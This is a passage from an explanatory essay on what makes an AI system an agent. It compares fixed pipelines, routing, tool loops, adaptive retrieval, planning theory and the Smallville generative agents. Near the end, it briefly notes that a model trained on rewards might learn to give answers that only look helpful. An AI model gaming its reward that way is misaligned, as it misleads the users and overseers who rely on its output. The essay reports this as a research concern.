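The small gaps in accuracy deserve less weight. Lwin and Kumar do not state how many times they repeated each run, so chance may explain differences of less than a percentage point. Their counts of passed tests also do not match, since the rows for the fixed version add up to 9,084 but the printed total is 9,006. Lwin is affiliated with Astrio, the company whose public repository holds the system's code. The researchers point out that translating COBOL has clear stages and reliable tests, which probably favours a fixed path,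 and that a more exploratory task might give a different result.

The experiment compared a workflow with an agent, as Anthropic defines those terms. Their translations were nearly equal in quality, so nobody could reliably tell from a finished translation whether an agent had made it.

### Agentless and what followed

The idea that a fixed sequence of steps can compete with an agent predates this experiment. In 2024, Xia, Deng and colleagues introduced Agentless, a system for fixing software bugs. It had a model find the code that needed changing, write several possible fixes and help to test them, always in that order, so the model never decided what to do next. On a standard benchmark of real bugs, Agentless rivalled the open-source coding agents of its day, which chose their own steps.

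That result depended on the models of 2024, and developers have since mostly let models choose their own steps. Qi and colleagues write that the standard way to build an agent in 2026 is a loop in which the model picks tools and decides when it has finished. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic reported that systems of several agents now work autonomously for hours. Agentless showed that a fixed pipeline could repair software well, but not that one would match today's coding agents.

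### Mixed designs

In many systems in 2026, developers fix some steps and leave others to the model. Qi and colleagues propose one such design, called LLM-as-Code. The developer writes the program as a set of functions, some of which contain only a description of a task in ordinary language. When the program reaches one of these, it sends the description and the relevant data to a model and converts the reply into the type of result it expects. Such a function can call others of the same kind, so the full set of calls is determined as the program runs.

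The design also limits what each call receives. A call gets the full text of the calls that led to it, but only a one-line summary of any other finished work. Its input therefore grows with the number of levels in the program, not the number of steps taken so far.

Qi and colleagues say that the model "cannot alter the program's execution path". They also describe a function that prompts the model to choose the next stage and then runs that stage. Another example is a search for security problems, in which the model chooses each action while the code enforces a maximum number of steps. In both cases the model does affect the path, within limits the developer sets, much as it does in routing.

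The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a set of tasks done by operating a computer through its screen. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, their system completed 93.5% of the tasks in the Chrome browser, 80.0% of those involving several applications and 100% of those in the operating system, using at most 15 steps. The same model under its own control scored 78.5%, 60.2% and 91.7% with up to 100 steps. These are large gains, but the researchers took the comparison figures from a public leaderboard and did not rerun the other systems. The paper also gives overall scores of 86.8% and 72.1%, which probably do not cover the same tasks, because no single weighting of the three kinds of task produces both the 86.8% and the overall scores of several rival systems.

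Other developers place an agent inside one step of a fixed program. *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for computer simulations of debris flows, which are fast slides of mud and rock after heavy rain. An engineer normally prepares a settings file, runs several programs in a fixed order and analyses the output. In this system, ordinary code runs the programs, because their order never changes and a model would have to work it out again on every run. One agent turns the engineer's description or sketch into settings, which the engineer must approve before the simulation starts. Afterwards, the engineer can ask for further analyses, and an agent chooses which tools to run and in what order. The model therefore chooses steps in the analysis but not in the simulation.

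A model can also write out the steps before the work begins. Anthropic added this feature to Claude Code, its tool for programmers, on 28 May 2026, according to Trilogy AI's *Claude Code's Dynamic Workflows*. The user describes a task, and Claude writes a script that can start up to 1,000 agents in a run, with at most 16 working at once. Ordinary software then executes the script. In its documentation, Anthropic describes the difference from its other methods as "who holds the plan". Claude otherwise decides turn by turn which agent to start next, whereas a script puts the loops and branches in code that the user can read before the run begins.

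Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how Jarred Sumner used several of these scripts to translate Bun, his program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The translation took eleven days and produced about 750,000 lines of code, which passed 99.8% of the existing tests. The translated version was not yet in everyday use when Anthropic published these figures, and Anthropic did not compare the result with a run in which Claude chose each step as it went.

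The 2024 definition does not clearly cover this case. The path exists before the run, as in any workflow, but a model wrote it. *Workflow vs. Agent* calls such a script an AI-written workflow, and would count the system as agentic only if it could revise the plan during the run. A user can save the script and run it again later on other files. The agents it starts will still choose their own tools, but no model will choose the overall plan.

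A developer could combine the document pipeline with an agent in similar ways. An agent could replace the single search and keep searching until it had found enough passages, and then the filter would run as before. Or an office assistant that chooses its own steps could use the whole pipeline as one of its tools. The assistant would be an agent by Anthropic's definition, but the filter would still receive the same 20 passages, one at a time, and answer "yes" or "no" to each.

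## Is a model an agent if it runs tools in a loop?

An agent that chooses its own steps usually reads the result of each step before choosing the next. Many builders now define agents by this feedback. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.) He had avoided the word "agent" for years because everyone seemed to mean something different by it. He had collected 211 definitions on Twitter, which Google's Gemini sorted into 13 groups.

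A tool here is an action that the model can request in its reply, such as a search. The program around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. Either a person or another model can set the goal, which gives the loop a stopping point. The program resends the conversation each time, including earlier steps, which gives the system a short-term memory.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, also uses a loop to distinguish agents from other systems. In this loop, a system plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. The report does not count a system without this loop as an agent. It calls an agent's orchestration code the harness. The harness runs the loop, turns the model's text into actions, and turns the outcomes back into text.

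The document pipeline is not an agent by either definition. Its first call writes a search query, and the later calls read what the search found, so one output affects later inputs. But nothing goes back to the first call, so the model cannot write a better query if the search returns 20 useless passages.

Both definitions describe a kind of program, and neither is meant to settle whether such programs have agency in a fuller sense. Willison writes that AI agents, unlike people, can't form their own goals or take responsibility for what they do. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean only that it produces output people would associate with planning if a human had produced it.

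### Payroll programs, spell checkers and thermostats

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed existing definitions of an agent. One, from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it. Franklin and Graesser objected that, read loosely, this definition includes every program. If the environment is whatever supplies the input and receives the output, then receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting. A program that adds two numbers would be an agent, and so would the relevance filter.

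They therefore added conditions, defining an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment and that senses and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. A goal that a designer built in counts as the agent's "own agenda" just as much as a drive that evolved in an animal.

A payroll program is not an agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition, because its payments do not normally change what it reads the next time, and because it runs once and then stops until someone restarts it. A spell checker run on a finished document usually fails for the same reasons, but they thought that one that corrects words as the writer types might well be an agent. They did not explain this further, but their conditions suggest that it is because the checker keeps running while the writer works and each correction changes the text it reads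 afterwards. Both spell checkers could use the same dictionary and correct the same words, so the task does not determine whether a program is an agent.

A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. It senses the temperature and switches on the heating, which warms the room and changes its next reading. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result because they wanted the broadest class of agents, to which others could add conditions such as planning or learning. They also expected any definition to give strange results at the extremes. Another definition, which Willison (2025) quoted in a June note, also lists thermostats as agents, along with worms, dogs, companies and countries.

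The document pipeline is most like the payroll program. It starts when an employee asks a question, makes its 22 calls and stops. Its answer does not change the handbook. Franklin and Graesser add that a system is an agent only relative to an environment, so a robot whose only sensor is a camera is not an agent in the dark. By the same reasoning, the pipeline would come closer to being an agent in an office where staff posted its answers as notices, because later searches could return them.

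The thermostat passes and the pipeline fails, even though the thermostat only compares two numbers and the filter can tell a rule about assistance animals from a notice about a hot dog stall. This is because the definition concerns how a system is connected to its surroundings, not how difficult its judgements are. Reid and colleagues similarly say that chess engines and rule-based automation have agentic loops. If so, passing the test is a modest achievement, and the loop cannot be what makes language models seem different from older software.

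### Three kinds of loop

Programmers use "loop" for any repeated step, and most loops in software give a model no information about the effects of its output. Systems built on language models contain three kinds of loop.

In a repetition loop, the code repeats the same call with different material each time. The filter is an example, and none of its calls receives the reply from another. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows for such loops by defining a pipeline as a system whose designer fixes the control flow in advance, "loops included".

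In a revision loop, the model writes a draft, criticises it and writes it again, and each call needs the text from the one before. This meets a loose reading of Franklin and Graesser's condition, because the draft is the environment and each change to it affects what the model reads next. But a language model writes any reply one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If reading one's own text were enough, nearly every model call would count as an agent, and the definition would again include far too much. Revision can improve a draft, for instance by removing a sentence that contradicts the passages, but it cannot supply a rule that the search failed to find.

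In an action loop, the model requests an action and then reads the result. The agent in the office dog example searched the notices, found one that mentioned an annex, and searched for the annex. The model had not written that notice, so reading it could change what the model did next in a way that rereading its own draft could not.

The evaluator-optimiser pattern, where one call criticises another's draft, can be either a revision loop or an action loop. Suppose the developer adds a call to the document pipeline that checks the final answer against the kept passages and sends it back for rewriting if it fails. This is a revision loop. Now suppose the developer changes only where the code goes after a failed check, so that it returns to the start with the old query and the passages it found. The pipeline then contains an action loop, because the model writes its next query after reading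 the results of the last one.

A developer can also build an action loop without letting the model control it. Tang and colleagues describe GAR-meets-RAG, which alternates between rewriting a query and running a search, repeating this for several rounds. If the developer fixes the number of rounds, the model reads the results of its earlier queries but never decides whether to search again. This is still a pipeline by Tang and colleagues' definition. Willison's wording could be read either way, because a fixed number of rounds is also a stopping condition. Conversely, a model that routes a message to one of two departments controls the next step but receives no feedback.

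When a model runs tools in a loop, each model call is still one request and one reply. The harness, the program that calls the model, runs the loop. Franklin and Graesser write that an agent needs no other entity to feed it input or interpret its output. A language model always needs a program to do both. The model and harness together can meet this condition, so the combination is a better candidate for an agent than the model alone.

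### When the model decides whether to search

Tool use and loops often occur together, but they are separate features. *The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025), a paper on systems that recommend products, lists four core capabilities: planning, memory, tool use and operating in a closed loop. The document pipeline has neither tool use nor a closed loop. It does use a search engine, but the model doesn't decide whether a search takes place.

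Other systems let the model decide whether to search, which researchers call adaptive retrieval. One example is in *Self-RAG* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual term for answering from retrieved text). Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write special marks among its ordinary words, and the system produces an answer one sentence at a time.

1. The model reads the question and whatever it has written so far, and marks whether fetching passages would help.
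2. If the mark is "yes", a search component fetches passages, using the question and the latest sentence as its query.
3. For each passage separately, the model marks the passage as relevant or irrelevant and writes a possible next sentence.
4. The model marks how far the passage supports that sentence (fully, partially or not at all) and rates its usefulness from 1 to 5.
5. The code scores the candidate sentences, keeps the two best, and returns to the first step to continue the answer.

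If the first mark is "no", the model writes the next sentence without passages and rates its usefulness. To score a candidate in the fifth step, the code adds the model's probability for the sentence to a weighted sum of the marks:

score = p(sentence) + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness,

where each of the last three terms uses the probability that the model gave to the best possible mark. A developer who wants better-supported answers can raise the weight on support without retraining the model.

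Self-RAG learned the marks from 150,000 training examples. Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label thousands of examples, trained a second model to imitate those labels, and used that model to insert the marks into the training examples. The smaller version of Self-RAG correctly answered 54.9% of questions about obscure subjects, compared with 48.7% for the same base model trained on the same examples without marks and always given passages. This comparison tests the whole method at once, so the gain may come more from checking the passages than from deciding when to search.

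In Self-RAG, the code can start a search whenever the probability of a "yes" mark exceeds a threshold, so the model alone does not determine whether a search happens. Asai and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2 for most tasks. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.7, the code searches even though "no" is more likely. For a task that required citations, they set the threshold at 0, which in practice means always searching. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes adaptive retrieval as a model that "introspects about its own confidence". In Self-RAG, this amounts to comparing the probability of a trained mark with a number that a developer chose.

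Researchers disagree on how to classify such a system. Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, count Self-RAG as an enhanced pipeline. Tang and colleagues define an agent as a system in which the model chooses whether to retrieve, what to retrieve and how often. Self-RAG's model has a large part in choosing whether and how often to retrieve, but it never writes a query and affects what the search looks for only through the sentence it has just written.

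### What models do with a search tool

Later methods give the model a search tool and train it by reinforcement learning. The simplest version rewards any attempt that ends in the right answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists one of these methods, Search-R1, among those in which the model learns when to search. But *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a published Search-R1 model searched on every question in its tests, including the 27.6% it could have answered correctly from memory. The model's training had rewarded only right answers, so skipping a search brought no extra reward.

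Lin and colleagues' own method, AdaSearch, separates the decision from the search. In the first call, the model reasons about whether it can answer from what it learned in training, then replies "yes" or "no". The code then makes a new request without this reasoning. After a "yes", the code instructs the model to answer from memory. After a "no", the model may search up to three times, writing each query itself and reading three documents each time. To train the model for the first call, the researchers had it attempt each training question without searching, and labelled the question answerable if at least half the attempts were right.

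AdaSearch reduced unnecessary searching by 34% to 38% compared with Search-R1. Accuracy fell from 38.1% to 36.0% with one small model and from 40.7% to 39.0% with another. None of the models had more than seven billion parameters, so much larger models may behave differently. But *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models often search when it does not improve the answer, and that the problem was worse in complex reasoning models and in systems built for long research tasks.

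In AdaSearch, the decision to search is a routing step, and the action loop begins only after a "no". Search-R1 has the freer design, but it behaved just like the document pipeline when it came to whether to search.

Ferrazzi and colleagues compared a fixed pipeline with a model that could use a single search tool repeatedly. The model wrote better queries on average, scoring 55.6 on nDCG@10 against 52.8 for a pipeline that rewrote every query. But it made little use of the loop. It searched again in only 10% of cases, and when it did, 53% of the documents stayed the same on average. On the two collections used to test ways of improving the list of documents, the model scored 43.9, below both a single plain search (45.5) and a pipeline that rewrote the query and reordered the results (49.5).

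The model sometimes searched too little. In a test with claims to check against Wikipedia, it searched for only 49.3% of the queries that needed a search. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute this low recall to unnecessary searches, but recall measures only how many of the needed searches the model made.

In the 90% of cases without a second search, the program followed much the same path as a pipeline. A defender of the loop test can reply that the program was still an agent because it could have searched again. That reply is reasonable, but it means that the record of a single run may not show whether an agent produced it. To find out, someone would have to read the code or run the program on a question where the first search fails.

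### Tools that change something

A search changes what the model reads next but doesn't change the handbook. Franklin and Graesser don't make this distinction, because they treat affecting what one later senses as the same thing as affecting the environment. Solomon Hykes, whose definition Willison quoted in the June note, jokingly called an agent "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop". In Hykes's diagram, the model acts on the environment and gets feedback from it. If an agent really has to change its environment, a system that only searches doesn't qualify, however many searches it makes.

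Suppose an office assistant can also register a dog with the department that runs the building. It submits the form, reads that the vaccination date is missing, asks the employee for it, and submits the form again. The department now has a new record that a later search can find. This satisfies even a strict reading of Franklin and Graesser's condition.

A model can also use a tool to change something outside the program without running in a loop. The developer could let the last call in the document pipeline request an email to the same department before the program ends. No later call would read the reply or learn whether the email arrived, so Willison's definition would not cover this pipeline. By his standard, tool use alone is not enough to make a model an agent.

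Relabelling the filter's replies as tool calls gives another reason to doubt that using tools is enough to make a model an agent. The model replies "yes" or "no", and the code keeps or drops the passage. The developer could instead give the model two tools, one that keeps a passage and one that drops it. The model would then make 20 tool calls per question, but it would have the same information and its choices would have the same consequences. A tool call, like a "yes" or "no" reply, is text that a program turns into an action.

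A model can also have an effect without tools. If the document pipeline wrongly answers that dogs are welcome, the employee may bring her dog the next morning, but nobody reports the result back to the model. An action loop needs something to carry out the model's request and return the result, and a person can do both. Someone with a plain chatbot can copy a command it suggests, run it, and paste the error message back into the conversation. The model can then use the result to suggest something else, although it has no tools and the person decides whether to run each command.

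### Four scales in place of one test

Each of these tests gives a yes or a no, but the difficult cases involve features that systems have to different degrees. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate systems on four scales instead. They compared seven definitions from computer science, including Franklin and Graesser's, and found autonomy, efficacy and goal-directed behaviour in all of them. They added generality, which fewer of the definitions mention. None of the scales requires a system to have mental states like a person's.

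Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Goal complexity concerns how many steps, subgoals and trade-offs a system can handle. Generality is the range of tasks it can do. In the autonomy table, the principal is the person or people who direct the system.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
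| 1 | Does one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | One goal, pursued directly | One specific task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take over | One goal, with a longer sequence of actions | Closely related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks; the principal gives input on critical points | Divides a goal into subgoals | Several domains that need different abilities |
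| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals | Most domains of human thinking |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Also creates its own goals | All human cognitive tasks |

Efficacy, the ability to affect an environment, combines two ratings. A system's impact can be constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. Its environment can be simulated, mediated (so that it affects the world only through people) or physical. With each rating numbered from 1 to 3, their matrix follows the formula

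efficacy = impact + environment − 1.

A system with constrained impact in a mediated environment has an efficacy of 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. A system that can only observe has an efficacy of 0 in any environment.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems. The last row of the next table applies their scales to the document pipeline, which they did not rate.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
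|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 alone | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Document pipeline (not their rating) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools one level above ChatGPT-3.5 on three scales and the same on generality. They credit the higher goal complexity to stronger reasoning, so the tools do not account for the whole difference. Isolating the effect of tools would require rating the same model with and without them. Still, the ratings show that on these scales, tools and loops add to abilities that a chatbot already has to some degree.

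Efficacy is the easiest scale to apply to the document pipeline. The pipeline's answers affect the office only through the employees who read them, so it scores 2, the same as ChatGPT-3.5, whose answers also act only through their readers. Its generality is 1 because it does one job for one company, even though the model inside it could do many other things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have very different profiles in different surroundings.

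Autonomy is harder to rate because no person steps in between the employee's question and the answer, so the pipeline might seem highly autonomous by the wording of level 4. The better rating is 1, because the model depends almost wholly on the orchestration code for step-by-step guidance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are interested in systems that work out a sequence of actions without such guidance, and they allow that the outside direction can come from a control mechanism instead of a person.

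I rated the pipeline 1 for goal complexity on the assumption that answering the employee's question is the pipeline's goal. Franklin and Graesser would accept that assumption, since they count goals that a designer built in. Someone who thinks the goal belongs only to the developer would rate the pipeline 0. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that an entity without a goal is not an agent, so a 0 would mean the pipeline is not an agent, whatever its ratings on the other scales.

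## Does an agent need a goal that lasts?

Many definitions require an agent to keep a goal for some length of time, which would exclude a system that makes one judgement and forgets it. Smith, Cypher and Spohrer (1994) gave an early version in their paper on KidSim, a program they designed at Apple so that children could build simulations without learning a programming language. They defined an agent as "a persistent software entity dedicated to a specific purpose". The word "persistent" separates agents from subroutines, pieces of code that a program calls for one job, such as working out a square root. A monkey in a KidSim jungle, for example, stays on the board from one clock tick to the next, with its own properties and rules, such as one for jumping over rocks. Franklin and Graesser, who included action over time in their own definition, called the persistence requirement new and important.

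A filter call in the document pipeline is like a subroutine, because it is over as soon as the model has replied.

A more recent version concerns the goal as well as the entity. In the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues describe agentic systems as able to take actions that consistently contribute to goals "over an extended period of time", without anyone having specified their behaviour in advance. They treat this as a matter of degree and allow the goal to come from outside the system, for instance from a user's instructions.

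The document pipeline works towards its goal for a few seconds per question, though it may help employees get correct answers for years. A long record of useful effects shows little about whether a system is an agent, since a lighthouse can also serve one purpose for a century. The pipeline falls short of Shavit and colleagues' description mainly because its developer specified the steps in advance.

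### What a lasting goal does

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a better reason to care about persistence. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he argues that people often settle on plans in advance, occasionally when their beliefs and desires make several conflicting options equally attractive. Suppose a woman could visit her sister on Tuesday or Wednesday and has no reason to prefer either. Once she settles on Tuesday, she buys a Tuesday ticket and turns down a Tuesday lunch. Her beliefs and desires favoured neither day, so Bratman concludes that an intention is more than a combination of beliefs and desires.

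*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this idea into a design for an artificial agent. In its example, someone has decided to attend a meeting. Because of this plan, she works out how to get there on time, rules out options that would make her miss it, and can assume in her other planning that she will be there. She also doesn't have to weigh every option at every moment, which would take so long that the situation might change before she finished.

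A plan can only do this if it is fairly stable. In the design, one component removes options that conflict with existing plans, and another can reopen a plan when something important enough happens. An agent gets little benefit from its plans if it reopens them too readily, but it will miss serious changes if it almost never does. Plans are also usually partial. Someone can decide to buy a book without yet deciding which route to take to the shop or which card to pay with.

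By this account, a lasting goal has to stay the same and affect later choices, so a note that nobody reads again would not count.

Not every action needs a lasting goal, though. Someone who holds a door open for a stranger has a purpose that lasts only about five seconds, but hardly anyone would deny that she acted. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, uses the term "planning agency" for agency in which earlier partial plans settle questions about the future. Failing the persistence test therefore shows that a filter call does not plan, but leaves open whether it could be an action.

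### Four places to keep a goal

A system built on a language model can keep a goal in four places. One is the model's weights, the numerical parameters set in training.

| Place | Who writes it | When it can change | In the document pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration code | The developer | When the developer edits the program | The order of searching, filtering and answering |
| Instructions repeated in each call | The developer or a user | Between any two calls | "Reply yes if the passage helps to answer the question" |
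| Stored notes or plans | Usually the model | While the system works | None |
| Weights | The company that trains the model | When the company trains the model further | General habits, such as a taste for certain kinds of text |

In the document pipeline, the goal of giving employees correct answers lasts because it is written into the code and the instructions. Each model call starts fresh and receives its part of the goal again.

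Suppose the code changes the filter's instruction after the tenth passage, so that the model must reply "yes" to any passage about food. The eleventh call will follow the new instruction and keep the notice about the hot dog stall. A person sorting the same passages would probably ask what had happened to the question about dogs, but the eleventh call's input doesn't include the old instruction. Now suppose the instruction stays the same, but the code switches to another company's model after the tenth passage. The filter still serves the same purpose, although a different model is making the decisions.

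The developer could also have the model write a note to a file after each answer, and have the code include that file in all later calls. A note such as "the March notice overrides the handbook on dogs" would be lasting information, but not a goal. A note such as "find out whether dogs may use the lift" looks more like an intention. But a stored plan works as a plan only if something in the system acts on it, and no step in this pipeline could carry this one out, so the note would just reappear in every later input.

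### The party in Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does act on stored plans. Its simulated town, Smallville, had 25 characters, all run by the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each character started with a paragraph describing its job and relationships. The model returns text describing what a character does or says, and the game turns that text into movements and conversations. Saying that a character "invites" someone is shorthand for this process.

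The program runs each character as follows.

1. The code adds whatever the character does or perceives to a memory stream, a dated list of sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty".
2. A separate model call rates the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking someone out on a date got an 8.
3. When the character has to act, the code selects memories and puts them into the model's input.
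4. When the ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the code starts a "reflection". The model reads the latest 100 memories and proposes three questions about them. The code finds memories that bear on each question, and the model draws general conclusions, for example that a student is dedicated to his research.
5. The model writes a plan for the character's day and breaks it into smaller actions, which it can revise when something unexpected happens.

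The code stores the conclusions and plans in the memory stream too, so they can become part of later inputs. To select memories, it scores each one:

score = recency + importance + relevance,

with each term rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation, using embeddings. Before rescaling, recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of hours of game time since the code last retrieved the memory. An unused memory loses half its recency in just under six days, and each retrieval restores it in full.

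Suppose a character's plan to hold a party scores 0.5 for recency, 0.8 for importance and 0.7 for relevance when a friend walks in, for a total of 2.0. An empty refrigerator noticed a moment ago might score 1.0, 0.1 and 0.2, for a total of 1.3. The plan ranks higher even though it is older, so the model is more likely to receive it and have the character mention the party.

Park and colleagues gave one character, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at a café. She invited friends and customers when she met them, and she spent the afternoon before the party decorating. Her friend Maria agreed to help and invited Klaus, her crush. Five characters came at the right time. The researchers had supplied only Isabella's intention and Maria's crush.

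Isabella's intention did much of what Bratman expects of a plan. It led to smaller tasks and affected what she did over two days. Yet each model call started afresh, as in the document pipeline, and the code determined when each kind of call ran. One kind of call, rating a memory from 1 to 10, was about as narrow as marking a passage "yes" or "no". The plan lasted because the code stored it and kept putting it back into the model's input.

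This kind of persistence depends on retrieval. If the code fails to select the memory of the party, the model writes the next scene as if the character had no party to organise. Park and colleagues list failing to retrieve relevant memories and adding invented details to memories among the most common errors.

The characters' goals also seem easy to replace. A user can address a character as its "inner voice", which makes the model more likely to treat the message as a command. When a user, speaking as the inner voice, told a character called John that he was going to run for office against Sam, John decided to run and told his wife and son. In another example from the same research, John and his friends had all agreed to vote for Sam. A single case proves little, but a person with a settled plan would normally want a reason before dropping it.

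### Beliefs and desires

Philosophers commonly explain an action by a belief and a desire. For example, a man goes to the kitchen because he wants coffee and believes there is some there. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) describes a common view, built on this idea, that agency is the capacity for action caused by mental states such as beliefs and intentions.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that systems like the Smallville characters, which they call language agents, have beliefs and desires. They also think these agents' lives might go well or badly for them. They suggest that the best candidate for a character's belief is a sentence in its memory stream with the same content, and that the best candidate for a desire is a stored sentence to the effect that the character desires something. They test this idea against several theories of what beliefs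 and desires are.

Dispositionalists look at how a system tends to act. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. Isabella meets this definition of desire because she tended to do things that would produce a party, given what her memory stream contained about the town.

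Interpretationists ask whether beliefs and desires make sense of a system's behaviour. Isabella's many conversations would have little to connect them without her goal of holding a party. Representationalists look for states inside the system that have content and cause behaviour roughly as common sense expects beliefs and desires to. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the stored sentences obviously qualify, since they can be true or false and they change what the character does.

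They accept that some theories would exclude language agents. On one theory, desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, so a system without conscious experience could not desire anything. Another defines mental states by their roles in human psychology, and a memory stream may be too unlike a human mind to qualify.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also write that the character met every resident of Smallville, invited them all to the party and asked what activities they would like. Park and colleagues describe a smaller effort, in which Isabella invited friends and customers as she saw them. The argument doesn't depend on the difference, because even the smaller effort lasted two days and served one goal.

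Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more doubtful about a language model on its own, writing that it isn't clear whether such models "have stable enough desires to count as agents". The document pipeline does little to resolve this doubt. It keeps no beliefs from one question to the next and never uses beliefs to form a plan. Someone could still loosely describe a run as combining a desire with some beliefs, because the instructions contain a purpose and the passages contain information.

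### Stored text and played characters

One objection is that a sentence in a file is only text. A shopping list with "milk" on it affects what a shopper buys, but the list does not want milk. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer that they attribute the desire to the whole system, in which the code and the model give the sentence its effect. The shopping list has its effect only because a shopper, who already has desires, acts on it.

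That answer raises a harder objection. If the model stands in the shopper's place, it may merely be writing what a character would do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a novelist who gives her characters beliefs and desires, then works out step by step how each would act. Her method is much like the Smallville program's, but nobody thinks her characters really want anything.

They reply by comparing the characters to a marionette. A marionette can move in complicated ways, but each movement is explained partly by the puppeteer's thoughts about it. They suggest that a system has its own beliefs and desires only if its behaviour can be explained without another being's thoughts about that behaviour. The novelist's characters fail this condition because she decides what each of them does.

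It is less clear that Isabella meets the condition. The same model writes for all 25 characters, and in Park and colleagues' prompts the character is often someone other than the model. One prompt has the model draw inferences from a list of statements about Klaus. If the model has beliefs about what Klaus or Isabella would do, it resembles the novelist. If it has no beliefs, there is no puppeteer, and the condition no longer excludes the characters. Strangely, then, a stronger case that the model has its own beliefs would weaken the case that Isabella is an agent.

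Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the model is part of Isabella rather than a separate being. They compare it to her cerebral cortex, the part of the brain that does most of the thinking. But people do not share a cortex as the 25 characters share a model, and no person's cortex works by answering questions about a named stranger. Park and colleagues do not claim to have created agents in this sense. They compare their characters to animated Disney characters and write that the behaviours "do not imply genuine agency".

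### A habit in every call

A model's weights can hold a lasting tendency without any stored notes. Laurito and colleagues found that the models they tested preferred machine-written descriptions, without being instructed to and with no memory to carry the preference from one choice to the next. If a developer cleared every file in the document pipeline, a tendency like this would remain.

The habit was far from consistent, since the order of the two texts often determined the choice. A model that picks whichever text comes first has shown no preference between the texts.

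A rough calculation shows how a real taste can coexist with so much inconsistency. Suppose a model sees every pair in both orders and chooses the machine text 70% of the time, and suppose position alone decides 40% of the pairs, the median in Żatuchin's reanalysis. In those pairs, it chooses the machine text exactly half the time. If x is the rate for the remaining pairs, then

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6x = 0.7,

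which gives x ≈ 0.83. In pairs that position did not decide, the model would favour the machine text about five times in six. The average would show a steady lean in one direction, while many of the individual choices depended on an irrelevant detail.

Ward raises a similar doubt about language models in general, noting that irrelevant features of a prompt may change their behaviour. He is more inclined to attribute agency to a system that pursues coherent goals robustly in many settings. He finds the evidence for current models mixed, though he adds that reinforcement learning (training by reward) arguably makes them more coherent. Even then, a model's goal may not be what its training rewarded. A model rewarded for helpful answers might instead learn to give answers that look helpful.

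Beliefs are easier to find in a model's weights than goals are. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B when a prompt contradicts something they have learned. For example, a prompt might cite an encyclopaedia for the false claim that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, actually made by Nissan, and then ask who made it. The model reasons in writing before it gives a final answer.

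To measure which answer was stronger inside the model, the researchers copied its internal state at each step into another run of the same model, in place of one word in a neutral sentence. They then checked whether the resulting text mentioned Nissan or Fiat. An answer's strength is the share of these checks, across all steps and layers, in which its name appears. The difference between the two strengths predicted the final answer. Boosting one answer steered the model to it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the test.

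These results suggest that something like a belief can guide a model within one call. But the researchers define a belief as an internal representation of a concept, such as Nissan, and a model can represent Nissan without believing that Nissan made the car. They also treat the models as agents from the start, so the experiment cannot show that the models are agents. The changes they measured last only for one context. In a new call without the false claim, the model can answer "Nissan" again, because that knowledge is in its weights. The experiment did not make comparable measurements of goals.

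### A goal or only a bias?

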